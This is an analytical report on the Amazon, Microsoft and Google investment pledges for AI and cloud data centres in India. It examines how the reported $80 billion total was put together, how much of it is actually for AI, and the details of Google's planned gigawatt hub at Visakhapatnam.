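# The $80 billion pledged by Amazon, Microsoft and Google for AI and data centres in India (July 2026)

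## The July 2026 report and the background needed to read it

Between October 2025 and June 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google announced plans to spend billions of dollars in India by about the end of the decade, much of it on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). On 2 July 2026 the Indian news agency IANS reported that the plans came to nearly $80 billion. Its story, *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026), lists $48 billion from Amazon, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Google.

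IANS credits the $80 billion total to "an analysis by One World Outlook", not to the Indian government or a company filing, and doesn't link to the analysis or say who publishes it. This matters less than it might, because each company announced its own sum and anyone can add up the three. But IANS also says that Amazon's new $13 billion commitment includes more than $21 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure, which is impossible. In fact, Amazon said in late June that the new $13 billion raises its whole AI and cloud plan for 2026 to 2030 to over $21 billion. The rest of Amazon's $48 billion is for other parts of its business, so IANS's opening line overstates the AI and cloud money by counting all $80 billion.

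"Nearly $80 billion" is best read as a journalist's running tally. In December 2025 IANS's *Amazon, Microsoft, Google bet big on India* put the same three companies' commitments at $67.5 billion, and Amazon's extra $13 billion accounts for the rise since then. Lokmat Times' *US tech giants bet big on India’s AI future* (2026), a version of the same story, added Meta, the owner of Facebook, but left the total at "at least" $67.5 billion. An opinion piece from the broadcaster NDTV put the total at almost $80 billion when Amazon's plan still stood at $35 billion, so its figure must have included other money or been wrong.

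### What the three companies sell

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run very large cloud businesses, called Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure and Google Cloud respectively. A cloud provider rents out its computers over the internet, so a bank or a start-up can pay for computing by the hour instead of buying machines. The industry calls the largest cloud providers hyperscalers. Amazon's cloud customers in India include the National Health Authority, the government's procurement marketplace and two large private banks, HDFC and Axis.

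The machines stand in data centres, warehouse-like buildings full of servers, which are computers without screens, stacked in tall racks. The buildings also hold storage drives and the switches and fibre-optic cables that connect the servers to each other and the outside world. Transformers lower the voltage of grid power, batteries supply power for the first minutes of a blackout, and diesel generators then take over. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which chillers or water-fed cooling towers must remove.

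The industry measures a data centre's size by electrical power because floor area is a poor guide to how much computing it can do. A large conventional site draws tens of megawatts, while the biggest AI projects reach a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts. A site that drew one gigawatt around the clock would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what six million people use at the Indian average. IANS's *India among frontrunners in global race for AI data centres* (2026) cites a projection that India will have about 6.5 GW of operating data-centre capacity by the end of the decade.

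When stating a data centre's capacity, some companies count only the power that reaches the computers, while others count all the power the site draws, including for cooling. A site that uses 100 megawatts for computing and 40 for cooling and other overheads is a 100-megawatt data centre by the first method and a 140-megawatt one by the second. Companies also tend to announce the capacity of the finished campus, which may be completed years after the first building is switched on.

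A cloud region is a cluster of data centres in one area, such as Mumbai or Hyderabad, that customers choose as a single location. It normally contains several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. The zones are far enough apart that a flood or grid failure should hit only one of them, but close enough (within about 100 kilometres, in Amazon's case) that a customer can keep live copies of the same data in two or three at once. An announcement of a new region therefore usually means several sites and several power connections.

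An AI data centre has the same parts as a conventional one, in different proportions. Its main component is the accelerator, a chip built for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own, called TPU and Trainium. A conventional rack might draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, whereas a rack of Nvidia's recent AI systems draws more than 100. Air cannot remove that much heat, so builders pipe liquid coolant to the chips.

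Where a company has reason to build a data centre depends partly on whether it will train AI models there or run finished ones. Training, the process that produces a model, requires thousands of accelerators to exchange results continually when the model is large, so engineers put them on one campus with very fast internal links. Using a finished model to answer users' questions, which the industry calls inference, needs fewer chips per task and is easier to spread over several sites.

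### Why build inside India

Companies have traditionally built data centres near their users to reduce delay. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so every 100 kilometres between user and server adds about a millisecond to the round trip. A round trip from Mumbai takes at least 40 milliseconds to Singapore and at least 130 to the east coast of the United States, and longer in practice because cables do not run straight. People notice this delay in video games, voice calls and card payments that involve a dozen exchanges between machines. Links to other countries also matter, and IANS notes that much of the investment goes to coastal cities such as Mumbai and Chennai because undersea cables come ashore nearby.

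The argument from distance is weaker for AI. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a chatbot takes several seconds to answer, and no user is waiting during training. If delay were the only concern, a company could serve many Indian AI users from Singapore.

Rules on where data may be kept matter more. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has required payment companies to store their Indian payment data only in India. Cloud providers that want to serve government bodies must also keep the data in the country. The general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, lets personal data go to any country that the central government has not restricted. But the rules under that act, issued in 2025, let the government require the largest holders of data to keep certain categories in India. A hospital chain or an insurer that expects tighter rules later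 may well prefer to keep its data in India now.

The providers market their services to customers with that preference. Amazon stresses that customers of its two Indian regions can store their data in the country, and NDTV reports that Microsoft offers a sovereign cloud, a service designed to keep data, and some control over it, within one country. The Next Web (2026) lists the Indian government's interest in sovereign AI among the reasons for the spending, along with the country's many software developers and few existing data centres.

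India is also a large market for AI. In February 2026, during an international AI summit in New Delhi, the American AI company Anthropic announced that India had become the second-largest market for its Claude models, with revenue running at twice the rate of the previous October. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put his company's weekly users in India at 100 million. Both companies rent computing from hyperscalers, so their growth in India adds to demand for cloud capacity. Many of those users pay nothing, however, so the user count is a poor guide to income. The three companies that made the pledges are assuming that Indian businesses and government offices will become paying customers on a much larger scale.

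A data centre in India need not serve Indian users. Lokmat Times presents the investments as a sign that India is changing from a market of users into a place that stores the world's data. If so, India's land, power, labour and tax treatment attract the companies more than its customers do, and India benefits differently than it would from data centres built for its own users.

### From a pledge to money spent

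All three sums are pledges, which are public statements that a company plans to spend a certain amount by a certain date. Pledges aren't binding, so if demand is weaker than expected, the company can spend more slowly, change the mix of spending or drop the plan without owing anyone compensation.

The wording around such statements quickly becomes more certain. Amazon writes that it "plans to invest" $48 billion, but in the same text quotes its chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying "We are investing". It also states that its cumulative investments in India from 2010 to 2030 "stand at" over $88 billion, although $48 billion of that is still to come and at most about $40 billion can already have been spent. Prime Minister Narendra Modi then welcomed a "record $48 billion investment" in a post that the Prime Minister's Office (2026) republished. Fortune (2026) was more careful in February,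 when it included the three companies' plans at the time in $200 billion of investments "in the pipeline" that New Delhi hoped would arrive.

Several steps separate a pledge from a working data centre, and news reports often fail to distinguish between them. A company may sign a memorandum of understanding with a state government, which records what each side intends to do but which courts will not normally enforce. Indian states sign many of these at investor summits, and many never result in a project. A project becomes more definite when the state's cabinet or investment board approves it, because approval usually settles the site, the concessions and the timetable, though the company may not have paid for anything by then.

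Spending starts with land, construction contracts and orders for equipment. Accountants class these as capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets. In an AI data centre, the accelerators and the servers around them typically cost more than the building, and a company can put off buying them until customers appear. A finished building without servers may therefore account for only a modest part of the sum first announced.

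Outsiders have trouble tracking spending in India because the three companies publish their capital expenditure as a global total, not by country. Better evidence comes from land records, grid connections, the accounts of their Indian subsidiaries and the opening of new cloud regions to customers.

### Lakh and crore

Indian sources often state sums in lakh and crore. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so a lakh crore is one trillion. At a round rate of ₹90 to the dollar, $80 billion is ₹7.2 trillion, or ₹7.2 lakh crore.

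*Global CEOs Line Up to Invest Billions in India’s Growth Story* (2026), a piece by the news agency ANI, uses this unit when it reports that India received over ₹70 lakh crore in foreign direct investment between 2014 and 2025. Foreign direct investment is money that foreign companies put into businesses they own or partly control. The three pledges together equal about a tenth of that figure. ANI presents the ₹70 lakh crore alongside new announcements as though they were comparable, but that money had already come in, across every industry and over more than a decade.

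### What the states decide and what New Delhi decides

A company that wants to build a data centre in India deals with both the central and state governments. The constitution gives some subjects of legislation to the central parliament, some to the states, and some to both.

The states have authority over land and, for the most part, water. A state government can offer a company an industrial plot and set its price, often through a state-owned development corporation. If it has to take the land from private owners, it follows a 2013 central law that sets compensation and, for some kinds of project, requires most of the owners to consent.

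The central government and the states share authority over electricity. Parliament passed the main statute, the Electricity Act of 2003, and a company controlled by the central government runs most of the high-voltage lines between states. A data centre's bill depends much more on its state, where a regulatory commission sets tariffs and, in most places, a state-owned distributor supplies the power. States also levy a duty on electricity consumption, which they can waive.

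The central government collects tax on company profits and customs duty on imported equipment, including servers. The states collect stamp duty on land deals. Both receive a share of the goods and services tax, India's version of value-added tax, and a state can refund its share to an investor. The tax holidays until 2047 that IANS mentions therefore have to come from the central government, while only the state can offer cheap land, a waiver of electricity duty or a refund of stamp duty. Because states compete for the same projects, a company can negotiate with several of them before it picks a site.

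## How the $80 billion is added up, and how much of it is for AI

The three pledges in IANS's story are $48 billion from Amazon, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Google. They add up to $80.5 billion, so "nearly $80 billion" is slightly low. The difference hardly matters, because the companies use round numbers. Google's figure is "approximately" $15 billion, and Jassy spoke of "over" $48 billion. It matters much more that less than half of Amazon's pledge is for AI and cloud infrastructure. Without the rest, the total is about $53.5 billion, two-thirds of the headline figure, and even this includes some spending on staff and training.

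### From $67.5 billion to $80.5 billion

On 7 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would invest $3 billion in India over two years. An Indian government web page, *Microsoft announces US$3 billion AI and cloud investment in India* (2025), lists AI training for 10 million people and more cloud capacity among the aims. IANS's total does not include this pledge.

Google (2025) made the earliest pledge in the total on 14 October 2025, when it announced about $15 billion over five years, from 2026 to 2030, for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam (Vizag), a port city in the state of Andhra Pradesh. On 9 December, after meeting Modi, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced $17.5 billion over four years, the German broadcaster DW reported. A day later Amazon (2025) said it planned to invest more than $35 billion by 2030. These three pledges add up to $67.5 billion, the total in the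 earlier count that IANS published the same day.

On 25 June 2026 Amazon raised its pledge by $13 billion, to $48 billion, which took the three companies' total from $67.5 billion to $80.5 billion. When IANS ran its story a week later, five-sixths of the money it reported had been public since December. The "record $48 billion investment" that Modi welcomed on the day of Amazon's announcement included $35 billion that the company had announced six months before.

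IANS described the money more narrowly as the total grew. In December the agency wrote that the $67.5 billion would build India's "digital future", and that Amazon's share would also go to logistics and small businesses. In July it described the whole $80 billion as money for AI and cloud infrastructure.

### What Amazon's $48 billion pays for

Amazon pledged $35 billion in December for "all its businesses in India", which include a large online shop, a delivery network and a video service. The extra $13 billion it pledged later is only for AI and cloud infrastructure. Amazon says its AI and cloud plans total over $21 billion, including the extra $13 billion, so only about $8 billion of the original $35 billion was for AI and cloud. The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, had reported that the whole $35 billion was for India's "cloud and artificial intelligence space".

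IANS reported in July that the new $13 billion includes more than $21 billion, which is impossible. IANS, or the analysis it relied on, probably misread Jassy, who wrote that the whole $48 billion plan includes "$21+ billion" for AI and cloud (Reuters, in The News International's *Amazon to invest additional $13 billion in India cloud, AI*, 2026).

Some of the AI and cloud money may have been pledged before December 2025. In May 2023, AWS pledged $12.7 billion for Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030 (*AWS’s long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores*, 2023), and the $8 billion could well be what remained of that plan at the end of 2025. Amazon doesn't state this connection in its announcements. If the $8 billion did come from that plan, a tenth of IANS's total had been pledged more than three years before the agency reported it.

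That leaves about $27 billion of Amazon's pledge for everything else. Amazon plans to open more than 20 warehouses and over 100 delivery stations in India in 2026. Some of the $27 billion may also be wages. Amazon says it has already invested nearly $40 billion in India, a figure that includes "compensation to employees" as well as buildings and equipment. It presumably counts the new $48 billion the same way, since it adds the two to get a cumulative total of $88 billion. Accountants normally treat the pay of warehouse workers and customer service agents as a running cost, and few economists would call it investment.

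### Why $53.5 billion is an upper estimate

Replacing Amazon's $48 billion with $21 billion and leaving the other two sums whole gives 21 + 17.5 + 15 = $53.5 billion.

| Company | Sum pledged | Period | What it covers | AI and cloud part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $48 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad; warehouses, delivery and other businesses | Over $21 billion |
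| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training, running costs | At most $17.5 billion |
| Google | $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | AI hub in Visakhapatnam, with data centres, power supply and undersea cables | About $15 billion |
| **Total** | **$80.5 billion** | | | **About $53.5 billion** |

The correction also changes each company's share. Amazon's falls from 60% of the headline figure to 39% of the AI and cloud money, while Microsoft's rises from 22% to 33% and Google's from 19% to 28%.

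Microsoft's $17.5 billion is the most doubtful entry. Its December announcement said the money would go to cloud and AI infrastructure, "skilling" (training people to use AI) and "ongoing operations across India", which include its workforce of more than 22,000 people in the country. Many of them write software that Microsoft sells worldwide, and the company would have to pay them even if it built no more data centres in India.

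The announcement doesn't break the money down by purpose, but pay could be a large part of it. If the 22,000 employees cost Microsoft an average of $50,000 a year each, which is an assumption and not a published figure, the total would be roughly $1.1 billion a year, or $4.4 billion over the four years, a quarter of the pledge. Excluding that would lower the three companies' AI and cloud total to about $49 billion.

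Amazon's $21 billion may also include such costs. Amazon describes it as money for "expanding and supporting" AI and cloud infrastructure, and "supporting" could cover electricity bills and technicians' pay.

Google's $15 billion is closer to pure infrastructure spending, although not all of it will buy computers, since it also covers a landing point for several undersea cables. Google also plans power lines, clean energy and energy storage with local partners, but did not specify in its announcement how much of that cost is included in the $15 billion. A large data centre needs all of these, so it is reasonable to count them as AI and cloud infrastructure. But dividing $15 billion by the price of a chip would overestimate how many accelerators the pledge will pay for.

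The announcements don't separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, so they can't be used to work out how much of the $53.5 billion is for AI alone. The same building can hold servers for a bank's records and accelerators for a chatbot, and a provider can change the mix as demand changes. When Microsoft opened its new cloud region in Hyderabad in August 2026, an executive at HDFC Bank said the bank would use it for AI and for disaster recovery, which means keeping a second copy of its systems in case the first fails. Google likewise said in its announcement that the Visakhapatnam campus will help meet demand for "digital services" in India and abroad.

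A company can also relabel an investment without changing its plans. In 2023, AWS's $12.7 billion was for "cloud infrastructure". By 4 December 2025, Amazon (2025) said it was "on track" to invest the same $12.7 billion in "cloud and AI infrastructure". Amazon may have shifted some of the money towards accelerators, but the change of wording is not evidence that it did. So $53.5 billion is best treated as an upper limit on the amount for AI.

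### What the pledges come to per year

The pledges cover different periods, so comparing the totals understates Microsoft's yearly spending relative to the other two. Amazon's $48 billion over five years is $9.6 billion a year, and Google's $15 billion, also over five years, is $3 billion a year. Microsoft plans to spend its $17.5 billion in four years, or about $4.4 billion a year. Together the three would spend an average of about $17 billion a year from 2026 to 2029. The figure falls to $12.6 billion in 2030 only because Microsoft's pledge ends in 2029, and the company is unlikely to stop spending in India then.

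For AI and cloud alone, Amazon's pledge averages $4.2 billion a year. The three companies' pledges together come to about $11.6 billion a year until 2029 and $7.2 billion in 2030. Microsoft's average, at up to $4.4 billion, is level with Amazon's or slightly higher, although Amazon's headline pledge is nearly three times as large. If a quarter of Microsoft's money goes on pay, as in the calculation above, its average falls to $3.3 billion, clearly below Amazon's.

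Google's average may turn out lower than $3 billion a year. In August 2026, Business Standard's *Google eyes first phase of Vizag AI hub by 2028* (2026) reported that Google expected the first phase to be operational by late 2028 and aimed to complete all phases over the next five years. That would extend the work to August 2031, after the period in the original pledge. If Google spread the $15 billion over the six years from 2026 to 2031, its average would be $2.5 billion a year, and the three companies' AI and cloud average until 2029 would be about $11.1 billion a year. But Google has not announced a new spending period, and it may pay for most of the equipment before the last building opens.

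These averages are large compared with what the companies spent before. Amazon has spent nearly $40 billion since 2010, or roughly $2.5 billion a year, about a quarter of the planned rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase, because Amazon's Indian business was tiny in the early years and the company must have been spending well above that average by 2025. Microsoft's earlier pledge was $3 billion over two years, or $1.5 billion a year, so its new pledge appears to nearly triple the annual rate. Some of that increase may come from a wider definition, because the title of Microsoft's $3 billion announcement mentions infrastructure, skills and innovation but not the ongoing operations that the new sum includes.

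Actual spending will be uneven, because a project that opens in phases needs its most expensive equipment late. Google could average $3 billion a year while spending much less than that in 2026 and much more in 2029.

### How repetition inflates the totals

Companies often repeat a large pledge when they have something new to announce, and some journalists then report the old sum as new. Google's $15 billion pledge is the clearest case. Two articles published on 25 June 2026, IANS's *Global firms double down on India with multi-billion dollar investment commitments* and ANI's *Global CEOs Line Up to Invest Billions in India’s Growth Story*, dated the pledge to February 2026, four months after Google made it.

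The $15 billion that Google mentioned at the AI summit in New Delhi in February was the same pledge it had made in October. Google's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a summary of what it announced there, introduces the sum with "We recently announced". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the Visakhapatnam hub "part of our $15 billion infrastructure investment in India" in his summit speech, published as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (2026). The new announcement was America-India Connect, a plan for more fibre-optic routes between the United States, India and several places in the southern hemisphere.

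Some of the coverage lost this distinction. News On AIR's *Google Announces $15 Billion 'America-India Connect' Subsea Cable Initiative* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, presented the whole $15 billion as cable spending in its headline, although the text below correctly described the cables as part of a $15 billion investment. The Free Press Journal's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Pichai had "announced" a $15 billion investment, but its headline and opening did not mention that the pledge was four months old. A reader who saw a headline about a $15 billion AI hub in October and another about a $15 billion cable project in February could easily conclude that Google had promised $30 billion.

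Pichai's phrase "part of" leaves it unclear whether the whole $15 billion is for the Visakhapatnam hub. In October, Google's *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment* stated that the money "will establish" the hub, which suggests that all of it is. If the hub is only part of the investment, some of the money will go elsewhere in India. Either way, there is one sum of $15 billion. *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) still gave that figure for the hub in October 2026.

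Microsoft's larger figure combines the $17.5 billion pledge with the $3 billion it pledged in January 2025. Microsoft (2026) referred to a "$20.5 billion investment commitment" to India when it opened its Hyderabad region on 6 August 2026. Microsoft can fairly add the two pledges, since it described the later one as coming on top of the earlier one. But the $3 billion covers 2025 and 2026, so the company will have spent some of it before the period of the other pledges began. By September IANS was also using the higher figure, in a story that the website Prokerala carried as *Microsoft launches 4th cloud region in India*. If the agency updated its July total with that figure, the total would be $83.5 billion without any new pledge.

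The effect is greatest when someone adds up announcements instead of pledges. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the three companies announced figures of $3 billion, $15 billion, $17.5 billion, $35 billion, $15 billion again, $48 billion and $20.5 billion. These add up to $154 billion, but the pledges behind them total $83.5 billion, including Microsoft's first $3 billion.

Totals that cover more companies are harder to check and can be wrong. The website NewKerala.com republished IANS's June article as *Global Firms Invest Billions in India's Economy* (2026) and added a summary that puts the commitments at "over $100 billion". IANS's text gives no total, and the sums it lists add up to about $95 billion: $48 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the Australian data-centre operator AirTrunk, $15 billion from Google, and three much smaller sums from a Canadian pension fund and two European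 manufacturers.

The $80.5 billion also overlaps with the $200 billion total that Fortune reported in February 2026, which already included the three companies' pledges of $67.5 billion at the time. Only the $13 billion that Amazon added in June would be new, so adding the two totals together would count $67.5 billion twice.

Double counting is harder to spot when two companies pay for the same project. Operators such as AirTrunk build data centres and lease them, often to large cloud companies. If Amazon, Microsoft or Google counts the rent on such a building towards its pledge, and the operator counts the construction cost towards its own, adding the two pledges together includes the building twice. Google is developing its Visakhapatnam campus with two Indian partners, the data-centre company AdaniConneX and the telecoms company Airtel. Google did not say in its announcement whether the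 $15 billion includes any of their spending.

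## Google: a gigawatt AI hub at Visakhapatnam

Google plans to spend most or all of its $15 billion in and around Visakhapatnam, a port of about two million people on the Bay of Bengal. It wants to build three data-centre campuses with a combined capacity of one gigawatt, undersea cables linking them to other continents, and new power lines to supply them. An AFP report in Dawn, *Google breaks ground on AI megahub in India* (2026), described the project as Google's largest AI hub outside the United States.

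### From approval to groundbreaking

Google and the government of Andhra Pradesh signed a memorandum of understanding in December 2024, and Raiden Infotech India, a Google subsidiary, submitted the formal proposal the following year. The State Investment Promotion Board, chaired by Chief Minister N. Chandrababu Naidu, approved it on 8 October 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Gets Andhra Nod for $10 Billion Vizag Data Center Cluster*, the board cleared 30 proposals worth ₹1.14 trillion that day. Raiden's, at ₹87,520 crore (₹875 billion), was more than three-quarters of the total.

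Six days later Google announced its pledge and, in New Delhi, signed another memorandum with the state. The state cabinet approved the land transfer on 28 November, and the government issued the order on 2 December. Google broke ground on 28 April 2026 at Tarluvada, a village north of the city. Naidu and the central government's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, attended.

On 29 July 2026, Adani Enterprises (2026) told investors that it had signed a new contract for 400 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Outlook Business' *30000 crore for 400 MW* identified this as the first phase of Google's hub. The contract is better evidence of progress than a groundbreaking ceremony, which commits a company to very little.

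The expected completion dates differ. Aruna (2026), in *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*, reported Naidu's announcement in November 2026 that the data centre would be complete and open by August 15, 2028, India's Independence Day. Google has said only that the first phase should be running by late 2028. The Adani Group, its main construction partner, expects the first 400 megawatts within two and a half years. Even if that period began with the April groundbreaking, it would end in October 2028, two months after Naidu's date.

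The full gigawatt will take longer. Outlook Business estimated that completing construction and installing the customer's equipment would take 40 to 48 months, which means August 2029 at the earliest. Adani Enterprises forecast that its operating capacity across all its data centres would rise from about 65 megawatts to just over 470 in the next two to three years. So Naidu may be able to inaugurate a first building in August 2028, but the full gigawatt is very unlikely to be ready by then.

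### Three campuses on two sides of the city

Tarluvada and Adavivaram are in Visakhapatnam district, and Rambilli is in Anakapalli district to the south. In the table, Raiden's original requests come from Outlook Business' *Google to Invest $10 Bn in Building 1 GW Data-Centre Cluster*, and the land figures come from *Google to begin work on its data centre hub in Andhra Pradesh* (April 2026).

| Campus | Land requested, October 2025 | Land approved by April 2026 | Power requested |
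|---|---|---|---|
| Adavivaram | 120 acres | 160 acres | 465 MW |
| Tarluvada | 200 acres | 266.6 acres | 929 MW |
| Rambilli | 160 acres | 174.8 acres | 697 MW |
| **Total** | **480 acres** | **601.4 acres** | **2,091 MW** |

Press reports give two different acreages because the figures come from different dates. The order of 2 December 2025 transferred the 480 acres that Raiden had asked for. By April 2026 the state's industrial land agency had approved 601.4 acres, which Business Today's *A $15 billion blueprint for a full-stack AI ecosystem* (2026) rounded to 600.

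The sources don't explain the extra 121 acres. The December order made the transfer subject to a land survey, which could account for the small change at Rambilli. But Adavivaram and Tarluvada each grew by exactly a third, which looks more like a new request than a correction. By then, the Adavivaram site also included land at Mudasarlova.

The power figure is harder to reconcile with a one-gigawatt project, because Raiden asked for more than two gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads could explain some of the difference if the gigawatt counts only the power that reaches the computers. But overheads add only about a tenth on average across Google's existing data centres, and even a much less efficient site would not need twice the power. Raiden may have included spare connections in case one fails, or room for later expansion. Expansion seems likely, since Reuters' *India's Adani seeks up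 to $5 billion investment in Google data center* (2025) described one gigawatt as the campus's "initial" capacity. The three requests are also almost exactly two, four and three times 232 megawatts, so Google may have planned nine blocks of equal size.

Raiden intends to buy its electricity from the local distribution companies, so the campuses will depend on the public grid. Google has committed to pay the full cost of the dedicated transmission lines and other equipment connecting the hub, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). It also plans to add clean power to the state's grid rather than supply it directly to the servers, so the campuses will draw the same mix of electricity as their neighbours. The added power will make that mix cleaner than it would otherwise be.

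### Why land cables at Visakhapatnam

An undersea cable comes ashore at a landing station, a building that supplies the cable with power and passes its traffic to fibre on land. Most of India's international cables land at Mumbai, on the west coast, or Chennai, on the east coast. Google argues that a third landing point, at Visakhapatnam, makes it less likely that one accident will cut off a large part of the country's traffic.

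The argument is sound for accidents close to shore. Visakhapatnam is about 600 kilometres up the coast from Chennai, so a cyclone, a ship's anchor or a power failure that disables the landing stations in one city will probably spare those in the other.

Whether the new landing point also helps with accidents far out at sea depends on the routes. Quigley (2026), in *Announcing America-India Connect and new investments to advance global AI access*, described three:

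- Visakhapatnam and Chennai to South Africa, where existing and planned cables continue around Africa to the east coast of the United States;
- Visakhapatnam to Singapore, and from there through Australia to the American west coast;
- Mumbai to Western Australia, and from there across the South Pacific to the American west coast.

The African route is the most useful addition. Much of the traffic between India and Europe passes through the Red Sea, where many cables lie close together in shallow water. In September 2025, damage to several of them near the Saudi port of Jeddah slowed connections in India. A cable to South Africa avoids the Red Sea, but the path from Visakhapatnam around Africa to the United States is roughly 30,000 kilometres. A round trip would take about 300 milliseconds, more than twice the minimum from Mumbai by a direct line. That delay is acceptable for backing up data,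 for sending a model's training results between continents, and for a reserve route when the shorter one fails.

The Singapore cable adds less protection because it will presumably pass through the Strait of Malacca, as existing cables from Chennai to Singapore do, and an accident there could affect both the new and existing cables. The new cable will still add capacity, and the hub needs a fast route to south-east Asia if Google wants to serve customers there.

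Only two of the three subsea cable routes that Google announced in February 2026 reach Visakhapatnam, as Capacity's *Google unveils three new subsea cables* (2026) correctly reported. Officials have overstated the number. At the groundbreaking, Vaishnaw spoke of "three subsea cables landing in Visakhapatnam", and Raiden's 2025 proposal also listed three. Google may add a third cable to the city later.

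Airtel (2025) announced that it will build the landing station with Google, along with fibre within the city and to other cities. The city network will connect campuses on opposite sides of Visakhapatnam, which Google could run as separate availability zones. The longer links matter because most Indian users live far away. Delhi, for instance, is about 1,400 kilometres from Visakhapatnam, so data would take at least 14 milliseconds to make the round trip. Alexander Smith, Google's infrastructure executive for the region, compared the plan to a hub with spokes running to the big cities, according to *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*, Deshmukh's (2026) Japanese summary of a newspaper interview.

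### Who holds the land and who builds

Raiden has the state's approval but will not hold the land. At Raiden's request, the state transferred the three sites to Adani Infra (India), part of the Adani Group, a conglomerate whose businesses include ports, airports and power stations. Adani Infra has set up a wholly owned company for each site. *Google to begin work on its data centre hub in Andhra Pradesh* also stated that Raiden had received the land, but that conflicts with the December order and the article's own account of the three Adani companies.

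AdaniConneX and Airtel's data-centre business, Nxtra, will lead construction of the buildings, according to Google Cloud's *Google Breaks Ground on India AI Hub, Launching a National Industrial Ecosystem* (2026). Google will then install its computers. Adani Enterprises and the American data-centre operator EdgeConneX each own half of AdaniConneX.

AdaniConneX will probably do most of the building, because it has the 400-megawatt order and its sister company has all the land. Airtel announced in 2025 that it would "jointly establish" the data centre with Google, but *Airtel plans $1 billion investment in Nxtra* described Airtel's role as mainly connectivity.

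Raiden gave the state a list of six "notified partners" and asked that all of them share in the project's state incentives. Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam* lists them as Adani Infra, AdaniConneX, Adani Power, Airtel and two Nxtra companies.

The hub is only partly Google's, though it is usually described as Google's data centre. Google designed the project and will fill the buildings, but Adani companies hold the sites and expect to earn money from Google under long service contracts. If Google cut back its plans after those contracts ended, Adani would need another tenant for the buildings.

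### How much of the $15 billion is the partners' own money

Jugeshinder Singh, the Adani Group's chief financial officer, has given the closest thing to a breakdown. In November 2025 he told reporters that the Google project could mean an investment of up to $5 billion for AdaniConneX, a third of Google's headline figure. He added that the details were not final, according to *Entrepreneur*.

On the July 2026 investor call, Singh put construction at ₹70 to 75 crore per megawatt, or ₹28,000 to 30,000 crore for the first 400 megawatts ($3.1 to 3.3 billion at ₹90 to the dollar). AdaniConneX expects to borrow 70 to 80% of this for about seven years, and its service contracts should bring in revenue for about ten, so it can repay the lenders before the contracts run out. That leaves ₹5,600 to 9,000 crore ($0.6 to 1 billion) to come from its owners or advance payments. The estimate excludes the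 accelerators, which the customer will supply.

At the same price, buildings for the whole gigawatt would cost ₹70,000 to 75,000 crore, or about $8 billion. The $5 billion Singh mentioned would pay for roughly 600 megawatts. He may have expected Nxtra to build the rest, or been thinking only of the early phases.

Airtel's contribution is less clear. Nxtra raised $1 billion in 2026, including $290 million from Airtel, according to Outlook Business' *Airtel's Nxtra Raises $1 Bn from Alpha Wave, Carlyle and Anchorage Capital*. But Nxtra runs data centres across India, and nothing shows that the money is for Visakhapatnam.

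The companies' statements leave it unclear whether the $15 billion includes the partners' spending. Adani Group's *Adani and Google partner to build India's largest data centre campus* (2025) described the hub as an investment of about $15 billion with "ecosystem partners", and promised "co-investment" in power lines, clean energy and storage. That wording suggests the figure is a total for the whole project. But Google Cloud called it "Google's $15 billion investment". If the $15 billion includes $5 billion from AdaniConneX, Google's own share is about $10 billion. If it doesn't, the project could cost $20 billion or more.

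The answer also affects how much of the investment counts as foreign. *Google to begin work on its data centre hub in Andhra Pradesh* reported that the project's backers describe it as India's largest single foreign direct investment. Any money that AdaniConneX borrows from Indian banks for the hub, or that Airtel contributes from its Indian earnings, is not foreign direct investment.

### Why the price rose from $6 billion to $15 billion

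The project's reported cost has more than doubled since mid-2025, while its announced size has stayed at one gigawatt. In July 2025, Reuters' *Google to invest $6 billion in southern India data centre, sources say* gave the first widely reported figure, which included $2 billion for renewable energy. The remaining $4 billion for the data centre is about half of what Adani's estimate now implies for the buildings alone. The early figure either covered only a first stage or was too low.

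The state's papers from October 2025 value the project at ₹87,520 crore, or about $10 billion. A week later Google announced a $15 billion investment. In December, Outlook Business reported Naidu's explanation that Google had increased its investment from $10 billion. But the land order that month, seven weeks after Google's announcement, still gave a figure of just over ₹87,500 crore.

A difference in scope may explain part of the gap. Raiden proposed three campuses in Andhra Pradesh, with their cables and telecoms links. Google Cloud counts the whole America-India Connect programme as part of the hub, including a new cable from Mumbai to Australia that bypasses Andhra Pradesh. Google's figure also includes clean energy and covers the period to the end of 2030.

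Another possibility is that Google counted its partners' money in the higher figure. The two figures differ by $5 billion, the same as the maximum Singh later gave for AdaniConneX. This may well be a coincidence, because Singh was giving an upper limit for a deal the companies had not yet settled. If Naidu is right that Google itself put in more, the partners' money isn't needed to explain the difference.

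The safer figure for the campuses is ₹87,520 crore, because Raiden proposed that amount and the state approved it. The $15 billion is for a broader plan whose contents Google can still change.

### What Google added in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 Google and the state government announced several additions to the project. The most significant is a plant in Visakhapatnam to assemble AI racks. Workers there will fit accelerators, cooling equipment and network hardware into complete systems, ready to install at the nearby campuses.

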